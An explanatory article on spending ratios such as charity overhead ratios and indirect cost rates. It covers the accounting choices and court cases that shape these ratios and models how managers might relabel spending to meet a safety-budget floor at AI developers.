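# Spending ratios as accountability metrics, how organisations game them, and their design for AI safety budgets

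## What spending ratios are and why organisations are held to them

A spending ratio is the amount an organisation spends on one purpose divided by a stated total, such as its total spending, its revenue or the computing power it uses. Donors, grant-makers, charity raters and regulators use these ratios to judge organisations whose work they cannot easily inspect. The best-known example is a charity's overhead ratio, which is its management and fundraising costs as a share of its total spending. The programme ratio is the remaining share. "Programmes" is the American accounting term for the services a charity exists to provide.

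A cap is the highest ratio that a rule, funder or rater allows, and a floor is the lowest. A 15% cap on overhead is the same rule as an 85% floor on everything else, because the two shares add up to 100%. A charity that spends $2 million meets either version by keeping overhead to $300,000 or less, so both put the same pressure on whoever keeps the accounts.

A minimum for one spending category can be restated as a maximum for another only if both ratios have the same denominator and the two categories together make up all of it. *Standards for Charitable Accountability* (2015), the code that the BBB Wise Giving Alliance applies to US charities, sets two limits that can't be converted this way, although their percentages add up to 100. Standard 8 requires a charity to spend at least 65% of its total expenses on programmes. Standard 9 caps fundraising expenses at 35% of related contributions,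 which are the donations, legacies and other gifts that the fundraising brought in. Suppose a charity funded mostly by fees spends $7.5 million on programmes, $0.5 million on management and $2 million on fundraising, and raises $4 million in gifts. It meets standard 8 because 75% of its expenses go to programmes, but it fails standard 9 because its fundraising expenses are 50% of the gifts.

### Why outsiders ask for a ratio

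Donors would presumably rather know how much good their money did, but that is hard to find out and harder to compare across charities. In *Busting the Myths of “The Overhead Myth”*, Styron (2021) imagines two hunger charities, one working mainly in war zones and the other in places with reliable food supplies. The second may feed twice as many people without being any better run. Each charity can track its own progress in pounds of food, but a donor cannot fairly use that measure to choose between them. Checking charities' claims about their results is also slow. Even at three hours per charity, which Styron considers cursory, a rater would need 30,000 hours to cover 10,000 charities.

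Most sizeable US charities already report their spending to the Internal Revenue Service in an annual return, Form 990, where they sort their expenses into programme, management and fundraising. Charity raters use these filings. Charity Navigator, for example, rates a charity from zero to four stars only if at least two of its four most recent filings are the standard Form 990.

A ratio is a single number, which lets a donor compare an animal shelter with a global aid agency. Donors do respond to it, sometimes more than makes sense. IZA World of Labor's *Are overhead costs a good guide for charitable giving?*, a research review by the economist Jonathan Meer, describes a field experiment that randomly assigned potential donors to four appeals. One group got only a request for money. Another also learned that a private donor had made a large gift, a third that this gift would match their own,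 and a fourth that it would cover the project's overhead. The overhead appeal raised three times as much as the plain request and twice as much as either of the others. Money is fungible, so assigning the large gift to overhead was only an accounting exercise, yet people gave more because of the label.

The same review gives reasons to doubt that the number deserves this attention. An overhead ratio is an average, but donors need to know how their next dollar would be used, and much overhead (rent, basic office support) stays fixed when one more donation arrives. GiveWell, an evaluator that studies charities' results in depth, recommended charities with somewhat higher expense ratios than those it passed over. IZA World of Labor treats that comparison as merely suggestive, which seems right, but if low overhead were a good sign of effectiveness, one would expect the recommended charities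 to have lower ratios.

Acting on the number creates a further problem. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as the rule that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. A number may track something valuable until money or reputation depends on it. People then look for the easiest way to change the number, which may do nothing for the valuable thing. A charity can lower its overhead ratio by running its office better, but it can also do so by sacking its bookkeeper or recording the bookkeeper's hours as programme work. A donor who sees only the ratio cannot tell which of these happened.

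### Ratings, grant terms and laws

The pressure a ratio puts on an organisation depends on who sets it and the consequences of missing it. Ratings and voluntary standards, such as the 65% floor above, are among the mildest forms. A charity that falls short may lose donations, but it breaks no law and can carry on as before.

A funder's condition has more force because the money depends on it. Suppose a foundation pays for a literacy project on the condition that overhead takes no more than 15% of the grant. A charity whose real overhead is 25% has to find the difference elsewhere or turn the grant down. Some funders in effect set the cap close to zero. Styron, who does not oppose ratios, acknowledges that foundations and companies sometimes restrict a grant to one programme, and the recipient then has to find other money for the overhead that the programme creates.

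Some spending ratios are set by law. IZA World of Labor reports that only a handful of countries have formal rules of this kind for charities, including South Korea, which caps administrative and fundraising expenses at 10% of the funds a charity raises. In Austria, donations are tax deductible only if the charity registers with the government, and registered charities must keep certain administrative costs, excluding fundraising, to 10% of donations. Legal ratios also apply to some organisations other than charities, such as US health insurers, which must spend a minimum share of premiums on medical claims and improving care.

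### Percentage limits before the US Supreme Court

American towns and states also tried legal limits on charities, and the Supreme Court struck them down three times between 1980 and 1988. Much of the Court's reasoning concerns what a percentage can and cannot show.

A 1974 ordinance in Schaumburg, a village 25 miles northwest of Chicago, required charities to get a permit before collecting money door to door or in the street. To get one, a charity had to prove that at least 75% of the proceeds would go directly to its charitable purpose. Salaries, solicitation costs and administration did not count towards the 75%. The village refused a permit to Citizens for a Better Environment, an environmental group that depended on door-to-door canvassing. The group reported that in 1975 it had spent 23.3% of its income on fundraising and 21.5% on administration. A local newspaper article, which the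 village attached to its court papers, put salaries and employee health benefits at more than two-thirds of the funds collected. Both sets of figures could be correct, because programme spending can be defined to include a researcher's salary, which the ordinance excluded.

In *Village of Schaumburg v. Citizens for a Better Environment* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled eight to one against the village. The majority reasoned that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech covers requests for donations, because people who make them usually also inform and persuade. Government may still restrict such speech for a strong enough reason, such as preventing fraud, but the restriction has to fit the reason closely. The village argued that any organisation spending more than a quarter of its receipts on fundraising, salaries and overhead is really a business posing as a charity. (The justices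 treated the 75% floor and the 25% cap as equivalent.) That argument fails for groups whose work consists of research, advocacy or public education by their own paid staff. The village could instead prosecute false statements directly or require charities to disclose their finances.

Maryland had a softer rule, which capped fundraising expenses at 25% of the amount raised but let officials waive the cap where it would effectively prevent a charity from raising money. In *Secretary of State of Maryland v. Joseph H. Munson Co., Inc.* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled five to four that the waiver did not make the law constitutional. The law still restricted charities whose costs were high because they were spreading information rather than committing fraud. According to the official summary of the decision, the statute rested on a "fundamentally mistaken premise that high solicitation costs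 are an accurate measure of fraud".

North Carolina then tried a sliding scale. A study had found that the state's largest professional fundraisers were keeping well over 50% of what they collected, and in 1985 legislators defined a reasonable fee in three tiers:

| Fundraiser's fee, as a share of gross receipts | Treatment under the North Carolina law |
|---|---|
| Up to 20% | Reasonable |
| Between 20% and 35% | Unreasonable if a challenger showed that the appeal involved no information or advocacy on public issues at the charity's direction |
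| Above 35% | Presumed unreasonable, unless the fundraiser proved the fee necessary for advocacy or for the charity's ability to raise money or communicate |

In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind of North Carolina, Inc.* (1988), seven justices of the U.S. Supreme Court rejected this as well. They pointed out that a charity may sensibly care more about total dollars than the percentage it keeps. Half of a $1 million campaign is worth more than 80% of a $100,000 one. A charity may also hold an expensive awards dinner to introduce its officers to philanthropists, expecting gifts in later years. Small or unpopular charities often have to pay a fundraiser more than 35% because donors are hard to attract. Being allowed to rebut the presumption did not help much, since the fundraiser would still bear the cost of litigation and the risk of losing.

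In a footnote, the majority allowed that percentages may not be completely irrelevant to fraud, but called the relationship "at best tenuous". It argued from precedent and from kinds of charity, and did not count how many high-cost appeals turn out to be frauds. The decision is therefore strong authority that a percentage is too imprecise a basis for restricting speech, but much weaker evidence about how well one works as a warning sign.

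The justices did not object to the figures becoming public either. In *Riley* they struck down a requirement that fundraisers tell every prospective donor their percentage before asking for money, but they said the state could publish the financial forms it collected. Fifteen years later, in *Illinois ex rel. Madigan v. Telemarketing Associates, Inc.* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously let Illinois sue telemarketers for fraud. The telemarketers had collected about $7.1 million for a Vietnam veterans' charity and kept slightly more than $6 million of it. One donor swore that a caller had told her 90% or more went to the veterans. The Court allowed the suit because the callers had allegedly misled donors about where their money would go, and the 85% fee alone would not have been enough.

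By then almost all states required charities and professional fundraisers to report on their activities, especially fundraising costs, and the public could generally read the reports. The First Amendment restrains only governments, so percentage limits on US charities survived in the thresholds that private raters published and in foundations' grant agreements.

### The "Overhead Myth" letter and current ratings

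In June 2013, the heads of three organisations that donors consulted for overhead ratios publicly turned against the measure. They were Ken Berger of Charity Navigator, Jacob Harold of the charity database GuideStar and Art Taylor of the BBB Wise Giving Alliance. In *The Overhead Myth*, an open letter to American donors, Berger, Harold and Taylor (2013) called the overhead ratio "a poor measure of a charity's performance". They argued that overhead pays for training, planning, evaluation and internal systems, and that many charities should spend more on it. They asked donors to look at transparency, governance, leadership and results, but said that extreme ratios can help to expose fraud and poor financial management. In October 2014, a second letter, announced in BBB Wise Giving Alliance's *Charities Urged to Crush Overhead Myth* (2014), urged charities to manage towards results and educate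 their funders.

Styron, who directs the rater CharityWatch, answered that much of what people defend as overhead isn't overhead. The salaries and training of programme staff, and the computers they use, already count as programme spending on Form 990. This is a fair criticism of the letter's mention of training, though finance staff, management systems and fundraisers do count as overhead. She also argued that charities can manipulate claims about impact more easily than financial ratios, and that the "extremes" are large. In a 2021 complaint, the Federal Trade Commission and state agencies accused a group of telemarketers of keeping up to 90 cents of every dollar from more than $110 million in donations.

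The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Berger and colleagues would also have treated a 90% fee as a warning sign, and Styron concedes that choosing a charity with 21% overhead over one with 23% is not a reliable way to find the better one. They disagree about how common the bad cases are and whether there is a better way than a ratio to assess tens of thousands of charities. Neither offers evidence for a strict cutoff at 15% or 35%.

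Charity ratings still use spending ratios, though some use them less than before. In 2023 Charity Navigator dropped the administrative and fundraising expense percentages, which it described as outdated. *Accountability & Finance*, its current description of that part of the rating, still includes a charity's average programme expense percentage over three years and the cost of raising one dollar. The programme, administrative and fundraising percentages add up to 100%, so the programme percentage still shows the sum of the other two, but the rating no longer includes the split between them.

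Charity Navigator's rating has grown well beyond that ratio and now counts 49 metrics in ten areas. Its *Spring 2026 Rating Methodology Update* (2026) introduced an impact reporting tool, open at first to 500 participants. Charities use the tool to estimate a cost per outcome and mark each figure as a guess, an estimate or a direct measurement. Charities used to earn points on some leadership and feedback questions just for participating. Charity Navigator now scores the quality of the answers, which the charities still supply themselves.

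CharityWatch has stayed closest to the older approach. According to its *Criteria & Methodology* (2017), analysts adjust a charity's reported finances where they think it necessary, and the programme percentage is one of two calculations behind a grade from A+ to F. The BBB Wise Giving Alliance gives no grades and judges only whether a charity meets its 20 standards. According to IZA World of Labor, the spending limits in those standards are lenient and meant mainly to screen out illegitimate charities. The standards are under revision, and the Alliance's *BBB Charity Standards Revision Project* set a target of the first quarter of 2026 for a public draft.

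Outsiders now also ask AI developers what share of their computing power, staff or money goes to safety, and some companies answer with pledges and figures. Outsiders find it at least as hard to judge whether that work has made a model safer as to judge whether a charity has reduced hunger, so a percentage has the same appeal. But developers file no equivalent of Form 990 that separates safety from everything else.

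## How a spending ratio is calculated

A spending ratio depends on which spending goes into the numerator, what total serves as the denominator, which period the figures cover and which legal entities they include. Charities make some of these choices themselves, and accounting rules determine the others.

Suppose a charity spends $10 million in a year, $3 million of it on overhead, so its overhead ratio is 30%. It then classes $0.4 million of its mailing costs as public education, because the letters give information as well as asking for money. It also accepts $2 million of donated goods and gives them to the people it serves, which adds $2 million to its programme spending. Finally, it moves $0.6 million of administration to an affiliate, a related organisation that files its own tax return.

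| After this step | Overhead | Programme spending | Total | Overhead ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original accounts | $3.0m | $7.0m | $10.0m | 30% |
| Mailing costs classed as education | $2.6m | $7.4m | $10.0m | 26% |
| Donated goods passed on | $2.6m | $9.4m | $12.0m | 21.7% |
| Administration moved to an affiliate | $2.0m | $9.4m | $11.4m | 17.5% |

The charity and its affiliate together still spend $10 million on the same staff, letters and offices, but a funder with a 20% cap would have rejected the charity before and would accept it now.

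If O is overhead and T is total spending, relabelling an amount x as programme work changes the ratio from O/T to (O − x)/T. Donated goods worth D lower the ratio to O/(T + D), even though overhead stays the same. Moving x to another entity gives (O − x)/(T − x), which helps a little less than relabelling because the total falls too. If the charity had relabelled the last $0.6 million as programme work, its ratio would have ended at 16.7%.

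US rules allow all three steps, but under different conditions.

### Programme, management and fundraising costs

The IRS's *Instructions for Form 990 Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025) explain which costs belong in each of the three categories on the return. Management and general expenses include the costs of board meetings, accounting, human resources and general liability insurance. Fundraising includes the cost of seeking grants as well as gifts.

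Some costs are classified in unexpected ways. Lobbying counts as programme spending if it directly serves the charity's purpose, as when a foundation for older people's health care lobbies state legislators to fund that care. The cost of winning a research contract that meets the funder's own specific needs is also a programme expense, but the cost of seeking a grant to serve the general public is fundraising. For a charity dinner, the charity subtracts the cost of food and invitations from the event's income in the revenue part of the form and leaves it out of the expense table. These costs, however large, are therefore missing from both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio, although indirect costs such as advertising still count as fundraising.

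Many costs serve more than one function. If an employee spends 40% of her time on fundraising and 60% on managing programmes, the charity must divide her salary between the two functions in the same proportions. The chief executive's salary normally belongs under management, except the share that covers time spent directly supervising programmes or fundraising.

Rent has to be allocated on some other basis. Suppose a charity pays $500,000 in rent, and its programme staff occupy 60% of the floor space but work 75% of the staff hours. Allocating the rent by floor space puts $300,000 under programmes, while allocating it by hours puts $375,000 there. The charity could probably defend either figure. If its accounting system doesn't already allocate expenses, the IRS accepts "any reasonable method" as long as the charity reports accurately and documents the method in its records. Kahn Litwin's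 *Cost Allocation* (2012), a post by an accounting firm, similarly describes the requirement as a "systematic and rational" system.

A charity may not use this discretion to spread true management costs over its programmes. An auditor's fee, for example, stays under management even if every programme benefits from clean accounts.

A charity's audited statements may also use different categories from its tax return. For example, Wegner CPAs' *Cost Allocation on the IRS Form 990* notes that membership development can have its own heading in the financial statements. Form 990 has no such heading, so the charity has to find a reasonable way to divide those costs among the form's three categories.

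### Mailings that inform and ask for money

When a mailing both educates people and asks for donations, accountants call its cost a joint cost. The current tests for dividing this cost come from Statement of Position 98-2, a standard that the accounting profession adopted after an earlier one, 87-1. According to the Journal of Accountancy, many commentators objected that the draft of 98-2 would overstate fundraising costs, while others objected that it was too permissive and would understate them.

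A charity can count part of a campaign's shared cost as programme or management spending only if it passes three tests, on purpose, audience and content. If it fails any of them, the whole cost of the campaign counts as fundraising. Belfint's *Joint Costs*, another accounting firm's guide, explains that a campaign has a programme purpose only if it asks people to do something specific other than give money. A letter urging people to stop smoking would qualify, as would one asking them to contact public officials or volunteer.

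A mailing is presumed to fail the audience test if its recipients include past donors or people chosen for their ability or likelihood to give, though the charity can rebut the presumption. The content also has to do more than describe the charity, because the IRS treats information about the organisation, or about how it has used or will use donations, as fundraising.

In the $10 million example, the charity can move the $0.4 million only if its letters asked suitable readers to do something useful besides donate. Calling a donation appeal "awareness-raising" is not enough.

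An organisation that passes the tests must still decide how much of the shared cost to move to programmes. CapinCrouse, an accounting firm, describes two methods. The first divides the shared cost in proportion to each component's direct cost, and the second in proportion to what each component would have cost by itself. Suppose a health leaflet costs $30,000 to produce, the appeal letter in the same envelope costs $10,000, and postage is $100,000. The leaflet accounts for three-quarters of the direct cost, so the first method assigns $75,000 of the postage to programmes. If each item would have needed the same postage when sent alone, their stand-alone costs are $130,000 and $110,000, and the second method assigns only about $54,000 to programmes.

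The effect on a charity's reported finances can be much larger than in these examples. *Abuse of Joint Cost Allocation*, from the California Attorney General's Office, describes the National Veterans Foundation, which the office required to amend its returns because the foundation had not met the conditions for joint cost allocation. The foundation had reported $7,752,823 of programme spending for 2009. Without joint cost allocation the figure was $929,234, a reduction of 88%. The reductions for 2008 and 2010 were 74% and 73%. Much of a charity's programme ratio can therefore depend on how it classifies its mail, though regulators chose this case to illustrate abuse, so it doesn't show how often charities misreport.

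Donors can find part of the evidence on line 26 of the form's expense table, where a charity that reports joint costs as programme spending must disclose the total and how it was divided between education and fundraising.

### Donated goods and the prices put on them

Charities report donated goods at their fair market value at the time of the gift. When they give the goods away, that value becomes programme spending. Goods they still hold at the end of the year count as inventory, so the charity in the example gets the full benefit to its ratio only if it distributes all $2 million of goods within the year.

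Form 990 excludes donated services and the free use of facilities, even though general US accounting rules sometimes require charities to include them in their financial statements. In an IRS example, a hotel donates certificates for 15 rooms a night to a disaster relief charity, which does not report them as a contribution. If another organisation buys the same certificates and donates them, the charity reports their fair market value, even though disaster victims receive the same rooms in both cases.

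The ratio also depends on the prices used to value donated goods. Suppose the goods are medicines that would sell for $2 million in the United States but only $0.2 million in the countries where the charity can use them. At US prices, the overhead ratio after the second step is 21.7%, as in the table. At the lower prices it is 2.6/10.2, or 25.5%, so most of the improvement comes from the choice of which market's prices to use.

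This choice led to a dispute in California. According to The NonProfit Times' *Charities Get Cease And Desist From California AG*, the state's attorney general, Xavier Becerra, issued orders against Food for the Poor, MAP International and the Catholic Medical Mission Board. He alleged that they had used noncash gifts to inflate the programme percentages in their fundraising appeals. A later order against Food for the Poor, quoted in the Catholic magazine America (2018), alleged that the charity had valued medicines at "very high U.S. market prices" although the drug companies had prohibited their use in the United States. Food for the Poor denied wrongdoing and appealed.

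The accounting rules gave the charities more support than the order suggests. The California Attorney General's Office itself tells donors that the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes US accounting rules, lets nonprofits use US prices despite such restrictions. The office objects that the practice makes a charity look larger and more efficient, and can hide excessive spending on fundraising, salaries and overhead. In 2019 it sponsored a bill, AB 1181, to address the problem, which suggests that existing rules did not clearly forbid the practice.

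FASB responded to concerns about donated goods by requiring more disclosure. Wipfli's *Answering FAQs around ASU 2020-07 and contributed nonfinancial assets*, an accounting firm's guide to the change, describes a worry that nonprofits were inflating drug values to raise both revenue and programme expenses. Nonprofits must now describe how they valued donated goods. If they used prices from a market where the donor bars them from selling or using the goods, they must identify that market. The change applies to annual periods beginning after 15 June 2021, according to the Journal of Accountancy. The accounting firm KPMG explains that FASB didn't change the valuation rules because they apply to many kinds of organisation and a change could have had unintended consequences. A careful reader can now find the US prices in the notes, but a rater who uses only the totals will calculate the same ratio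 as before.

### Which year the figures cover

Form 990 covers one tax year, which need not be a calendar year, so a 2025 return may include spending well into 2026. Much of what charities do spans more than one tax year.

When a charity promises a grant and pays it in instalments, the IRS lets it follow the general accounting standard for nonprofits, under which it reports the grant's present value as an expense in the year it makes the promise. If the charity in the example started with its original accounts and committed an extra $5 million over five years, its overhead ratio for the first year would fall from 30% to slightly over 20%, even if its overhead stayed at $3 million every year. The ratio would then go back up, because the later payments would add very little to its expenses.

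Timing also affects fundraising figures. Money spent preparing for a campaign in a future accounting period counts as a prepaid expense, an asset on the balance sheet, until the campaign takes place. The gifts may arrive later still, as the justices noted in *Riley*. Charity Navigator's three-year average smooths out only some of the resulting swings in the ratio.

### Related organisations and separate returns

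A charity generally can't combine its Form 990 with the return of an organisation that has a different employer identification number (the tax number of a legal entity), though there are exceptions, such as group returns that cover subordinate organisations. If a separate foundation raises all of a hospital's donations, the foundation reports the fundraising expenses and the hospital can accurately report none.

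Under the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule R (Form 990)* (2024), organisations list related entities and certain transactions with them on a separate schedule. But the schedule doesn't add an affiliate's management and fundraising expenses to the charity's own expense table. Anyone who wants a ratio for the whole group has to collect the related entities' returns and remove payments between the entities to avoid counting the same money twice.

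*Financially supported nonprofits and IRS Form 990 expense reporting* (Allen, Corradino and McAllister, 2024) used the IRS's Statistics of Income sample files to compare charities that received support from related organisations with charities that did not. Supported charities were likely to report zero or understated fundraising expenses and zero administrative expenses. Charities that received donations from a related organisation tended to have missing or low fundraising costs, while those whose related organisations paid compensation tended to have missing or low figures for both fundraising and administration. Most of these patterns were stronger when the support was larger.

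Allen and colleagues point out that researchers may misclassify some charities if they follow the common reading of zero fundraising expenses on Form 990 as data errors or signs of poor reporting. Kahn Litwin called it "ridiculous" to think that an organisation could raise $1 million without spending any money to do it. That is true of a whole group of affiliates, but one entity within the group may have spent nothing. The association doesn't show how many zeros have this explanation, or whether any charities set up affiliates to improve their ratios.

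The last step in the example is legitimate only if the affiliate bears the $0.6 million itself. If the charity reimburses the affiliate for paying the charity's own employees, the charity must still report that compensation. If the charity buys administrative services from the affiliate, it reports the purchase like any other expense.

How an organisation is divided into legal entities can also affect the reported value of donated goods. Legal Newsline's *Giving Children Hope charity allegedly inflated 'gift-in-kind' donations data* describes a California case in which the state alleged that two subsidiaries bought medicines and donated them to their parent charity. Giving Children Hope claimed the donations were worth more than $34.9 million. The state accused it of manipulating the data to mislead the public, and the charity settled.

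### Indirect cost rates on research grants

Research funders often express overhead as an indirect cost rate, which is indirect costs divided by direct costs rather than by the whole grant. Direct costs are expenses that a university can trace to a particular project, such as a computer bought for it. Indirect costs, such as software licences for every computer on campus, cannot be traced to a single project.

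If a project has direct costs D and an indirect cost rate r, the indirect payment is rD and the total is D + rD, so the indirect share of the total is r/(1 + r). A 15% rate is 13% of the total, and a 60% rate is 37.5%. Conversely, a share s of the total equals a rate of s/(1 − s). A foundation that allows 15% of its grant to go to overhead is therefore paying a rate of about 17.6%, slightly more than a funder that pays a 15% rate.

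Even this conversion assumes that the rate applies to every direct cost, and under US federal grants it usually does not. It applies to a base called modified total direct costs. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Modified Total Direct Cost (MTDC)* includes salaries, fringe benefits, supplies, services and travel in this base, but excludes equipment, rent, patient care, tuition remission and scholarships, among other things. It also excludes the part of each subaward (a portion of the grant passed on to another organisation) above a fixed limit. Suppose a project has $1 million of direct costs, of which $300,000 is equipment and tuition. A 60% rate on the remaining $700,000 brings in $420,000. The indirect share of the $1.42 million total is then 29.6%, well below the 37.5% it would be if the rate applied to every direct cost. In general, if r is the rate and b is the fraction of direct costs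 in the base, the indirect share is rb/(1 + rb).

An indirect cost is also not always overhead in the charity sense. In an IRS example, an organisation has $100,000 of expenses from a cost centre that serves several functions. It allocates $70,000 to programmes, $15,000 to management, $10,000 to fundraising and $5,000 to special events. A university's 60% indirect rate is therefore not directly comparable with a charity's 15% overhead ratio, because the numerators are defined differently as well as the denominators.

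Universities usually negotiate their rates with the federal government. Recipients without a negotiated rate can use a default, which a 2024 revision of the federal rules raised from 10% to 15% of modified total direct costs (Northern Arizona University, *Specific updates to Uniform Guidance*). The negotiated system remains in place. Congress blocked a proposed 15% cap on research grants for the 2026 fiscal year, and the White House budget office's proposed rewrite of the grant rules would not change negotiated rates, according to *Proposed OMB Rules Would Have Wide-Ranging Effects on Federal Grantmaking*, an analysis by NAICU, an association of private colleges. Congress has also barred the budget office from finalising that rewrite through 11 December 2026, according to The Legal 500's *Preparing For The Next Phase Of Uniform Guidance* (2026).

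## How managers respond to a fixed limit

Suppose a firm spends $100 million a year, including $6 million on safety, and a new rule requires it to report a safety share of at least 20%. It is $14 million short. Its managers could cut $14 million of other work and spend the money on safety, or relabel $14 million of existing work as safety. They could add $17.5 million to both safety spending and the total, as charities do when they pass on donated goods, making safety $23.5 million out of $117.5 million. They could shift $70 million of other costs to a company outside the count, leaving $6 million out of $30 million. Or they could miss the floor and accept the penalty.

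The height of the floor affects which of these responses is attractive. If the floor is a fraction f of total spending, an extra dollar spent on the favoured category reduces the shortfall by only 1 − f dollars, because the larger total also raises the amount required. Moving a dollar of other spending out of the total reduces the shortfall by f dollars.

| Each dollar that managers... | Gap closed at a 20% floor | Gap closed at an 80% floor |
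|---|---|---|
| Move from other work to the favoured category | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Relabel as the favoured category | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Add to both the favoured category and the total | $0.80 | $0.20 |
| Shift from other work to an entity outside the count | $0.20 | $0.80 |

A health insurer below an 80% floor closes the gap slowly by adding to claims. It may still gain from higher claims, because they let it charge higher premiums, of which it can keep up to 20%.

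### Rewarding one measured task among several

A spending ratio measures only part of what a manager is supposed to do. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, analysed what happens when an employer can measure and reward one task but not the others. One of their examples is paying teachers by their students' test scores, which critics expected would lead teachers to concentrate on the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

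In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker receives a fixed wage plus an amount α for each unit of measured performance. The worker adds effort to each task until the extra pay no longer makes up for the extra effort. If two tasks require the same attention and only one earns a bonus, the worker puts all their effort into that one. But the model also assumes that people will do some work for a fixed wage, and will divide that work between tasks however the employer asks.

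They apply this to a homeowner who can easily check whether a building contractor finishes on time, but not whether the contractor is careful. They show that if the job is worthless without care, the best contract has no bonus for finishing on time, even if the contractor doesn't mind financial risk. Any such bonus would draw the contractor's attention away from being careful.

In less extreme cases some bonus may be worthwhile. If the employer can measure the first task exactly and can't measure the second at all, the best bonus is

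α = B₁ − B₂(C₁₂/C₂₂).

Here B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. C₁₂/C₂₂, which comes from the worker's cost of effort, is the amount of unmeasured effort lost for each extra unit of measured effort. Suppose an extra hour of measured work is worth $100 and displaces half an hour of unmeasured work. If the unmeasured work is worth $120 an hour, the best bonus is $40. If it is worth $250 an hour, the best bonus is minus $25, so the employer should discourage the measured task even though it is useful. If effort on one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the bonus should exceed the direct value of the measured work.

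A safety floor measures what share of the budget a director spends on safety, but not how well they do other tasks, such as choosing good projects and stopping bad ones. A director who has to spend 20% can do so with expensive work of little use. The parallel with Holmstrom and Milgrom's model is imperfect because the bonus in their model rises steadily, while a floor gives no further reward beyond the threshold. The evidence they cite also comes from employment, not spending rules. Electronics firms, for example, tended to employ their own salespeople rather than hire independent ones when they found individual sales hard to measure.

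Holmstrom and Milgrom briefly consider a worker who can manipulate the measure itself. If manipulation wastes resources, the employer should weigh that waste against the genuine work the bonus produces. A simple model of a spending floor can separate these two effects.

### A model of relabelling

This model is illustrative, and its cost figures are invented. A firm spends a total of T and must report that at least a share f of it goes to safety. Without the limit, it would spend S₀ on safety, so its shortfall is D = fT − S₀. The firm closes the shortfall by adding an amount a of real safety spending and relabelling an amount x of other spending as safety, so a + x = D.

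Spending an amount a on real safety work costs the firm ka²/2, because it has to give up work it values more. Relabelling an amount x costs cx²/2, which covers the accountants' time and the risk of getting caught. Both costs rise faster than the amounts, because the firm gives up its least useful projects first and starts by relabelling the work that most resembles safety work.

The cheapest mix makes the last dollar equally costly either way, so ka = cx. Combining this with a + x = D gives

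a = cD/(c + k) and x = kD/(c + k).

The table applies these formulas, in millions of dollars, to the firm with T = 100, S₀ = 6 and f = 20%. The last row uses an assumed value of k = 0.1.

| | Relabelling is cheap (c = k/3) | Audits make it expensive (c = 3k) |
|---|---|---|
| Extra real safety spending | 3.5 | 10.5 |
| Relabelled spending | 10.5 | 3.5 |
| Reported safety spending | 20 | 20 |
| Actual safety spending | 9.5 | 16.5 |
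| Cost of compliance to the firm | 2.45 | 7.35 |

The reported share is the same in both columns, so an outsider who sees only that number can't tell whether the firm's safety spending rose by about half or nearly tripled.

Managers can easily relabel spending without committing outright fraud. Richard Steinberg, an economist who studies nonprofits, told IBJ, an Indianapolis business newspaper, that accounting is flexible enough for charities to change their cost ratios "without feeling like you're lying". His example was the joint cost of a brochure that also asks for donations.

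When relabelling is cheap, raising the floor does little to increase actual safety spending. Only a quarter of each extra dollar the rule requires goes to actual safety work, so raising the floor from 20% to 30% increases that spending from $9.5 million to $12 million. Introducing the audits while keeping the floor at 20% increases it to $16.5 million. The two policies cost the firm about the same, $7.2 million for the higher floor and $7.35 million for the audits.

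### When it is cheaper to pay the penalty

The firm's total cost of compliance is ckD²/(2(c + k)). If the penalty is a fixed amount P, the firm saves money by ignoring the rule whenever P is less than this cost. A lost contract or a bad rating works the same way as a fine, as long as the loss doesn't depend on how far the firm fell short.

Suppose the penalty P is $5 million. When relabelling is cheap, complying costs the firm only $2.45 million, so it complies, and its real safety spending is $9.5 million. Stricter audits raise the cost of complying to $7.35 million, so the firm pays the penalty instead and goes back to spending $6 million on safety. Stricter audits therefore reduce its safety spending unless the regulator also raises the penalty above $7.35 million, which would produce the $16.5 million in the table.

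A penalty of 50 cents for every dollar of shortfall avoids this particular problem. The firm still meets the floor when relabelling is cheap. Once audits make relabelling expensive, it adds $5 million of real spending, relabels about $1.7 million and pays $3.7 million for the remaining gap. Its real safety spending rises from $9.5 million to $11 million.

The cost of compliance also grows with the square of the shortfall, so an organisation twice as far from the floor faces four times the cost. Organisations start at different distances from the floor for reasons unrelated to their management. *Variations in Overhead and Fundraising Efficiency Measures*, a study of nonprofits' IRS filings, found that cost ratios varied with an organisation's size, age and field. The same limit can therefore be easy for one charity to meet and too expensive for another.

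### Thresholds and bunching

A fixed penalty for missing a floor creates a notch, a point where a small change in behaviour produces a jump in reward or penalty. Economists have studied notches mostly in taxation, and *Buenas notches* (Slemrod, 2013) describes a wide range of tax policies that contain them.

Kleven and Waseem (2012), in *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, developed a way to measure how people respond to tax thresholds, using the records of all personal income tax filers in Pakistan from 2006 to 2008. (The paper was published in 2013 as *Using notches to uncover optimization frictions and structural elasticities*.) A taxpayer who crossed a threshold paid the higher rate on all their income, not just on the part above the threshold. Suppose the rate rises from 10% to 12% at 100,000 rupees. Someone who earns 100,000 keeps 90,000, but someone who earns 102,000 keeps only 89,760.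 Anyone earning between 100,000 and about 102,270, which economists call a dominated range, could work less and keep more money by earning 100,000.

A notch should leave too many people just below the threshold, which is called bunching, and too few just above it. To measure both, Kleven and Waseem counted the taxpayers in each 100-rupee band. They fitted a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out a window around each threshold, and used the curve to estimate how many people would have been in the window without the notch. Bunching is the excess over this estimate below the threshold, and the missing mass is the shortfall above the threshold.

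Some people still had incomes in the dominated range, which would have been empty if everyone had noticed the notch and could easily adjust their income. Kleven and Waseem estimated that about 90% of wage earners in such ranges, and 50 to 80% of self-employed people, did not respond. They concluded that bunching would have been ten times as large among wage earners, and two to five times as large among the self-employed, if nothing had prevented people from adjusting. Weak bunching can therefore mean that people haven't noticed a rule or can't easily adjust to it, and bunching may grow as they learn.

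The same paper also studies a threshold set as a share of income, which is closer to a spending ratio. Pakistan taxed people as wage earners, at much lower rates, if self-employment provided less than half of their income. Kleven and Waseem found more people than expected just below 50% and fewer above it, which they interpret as people shifting income between self-employment and wages.

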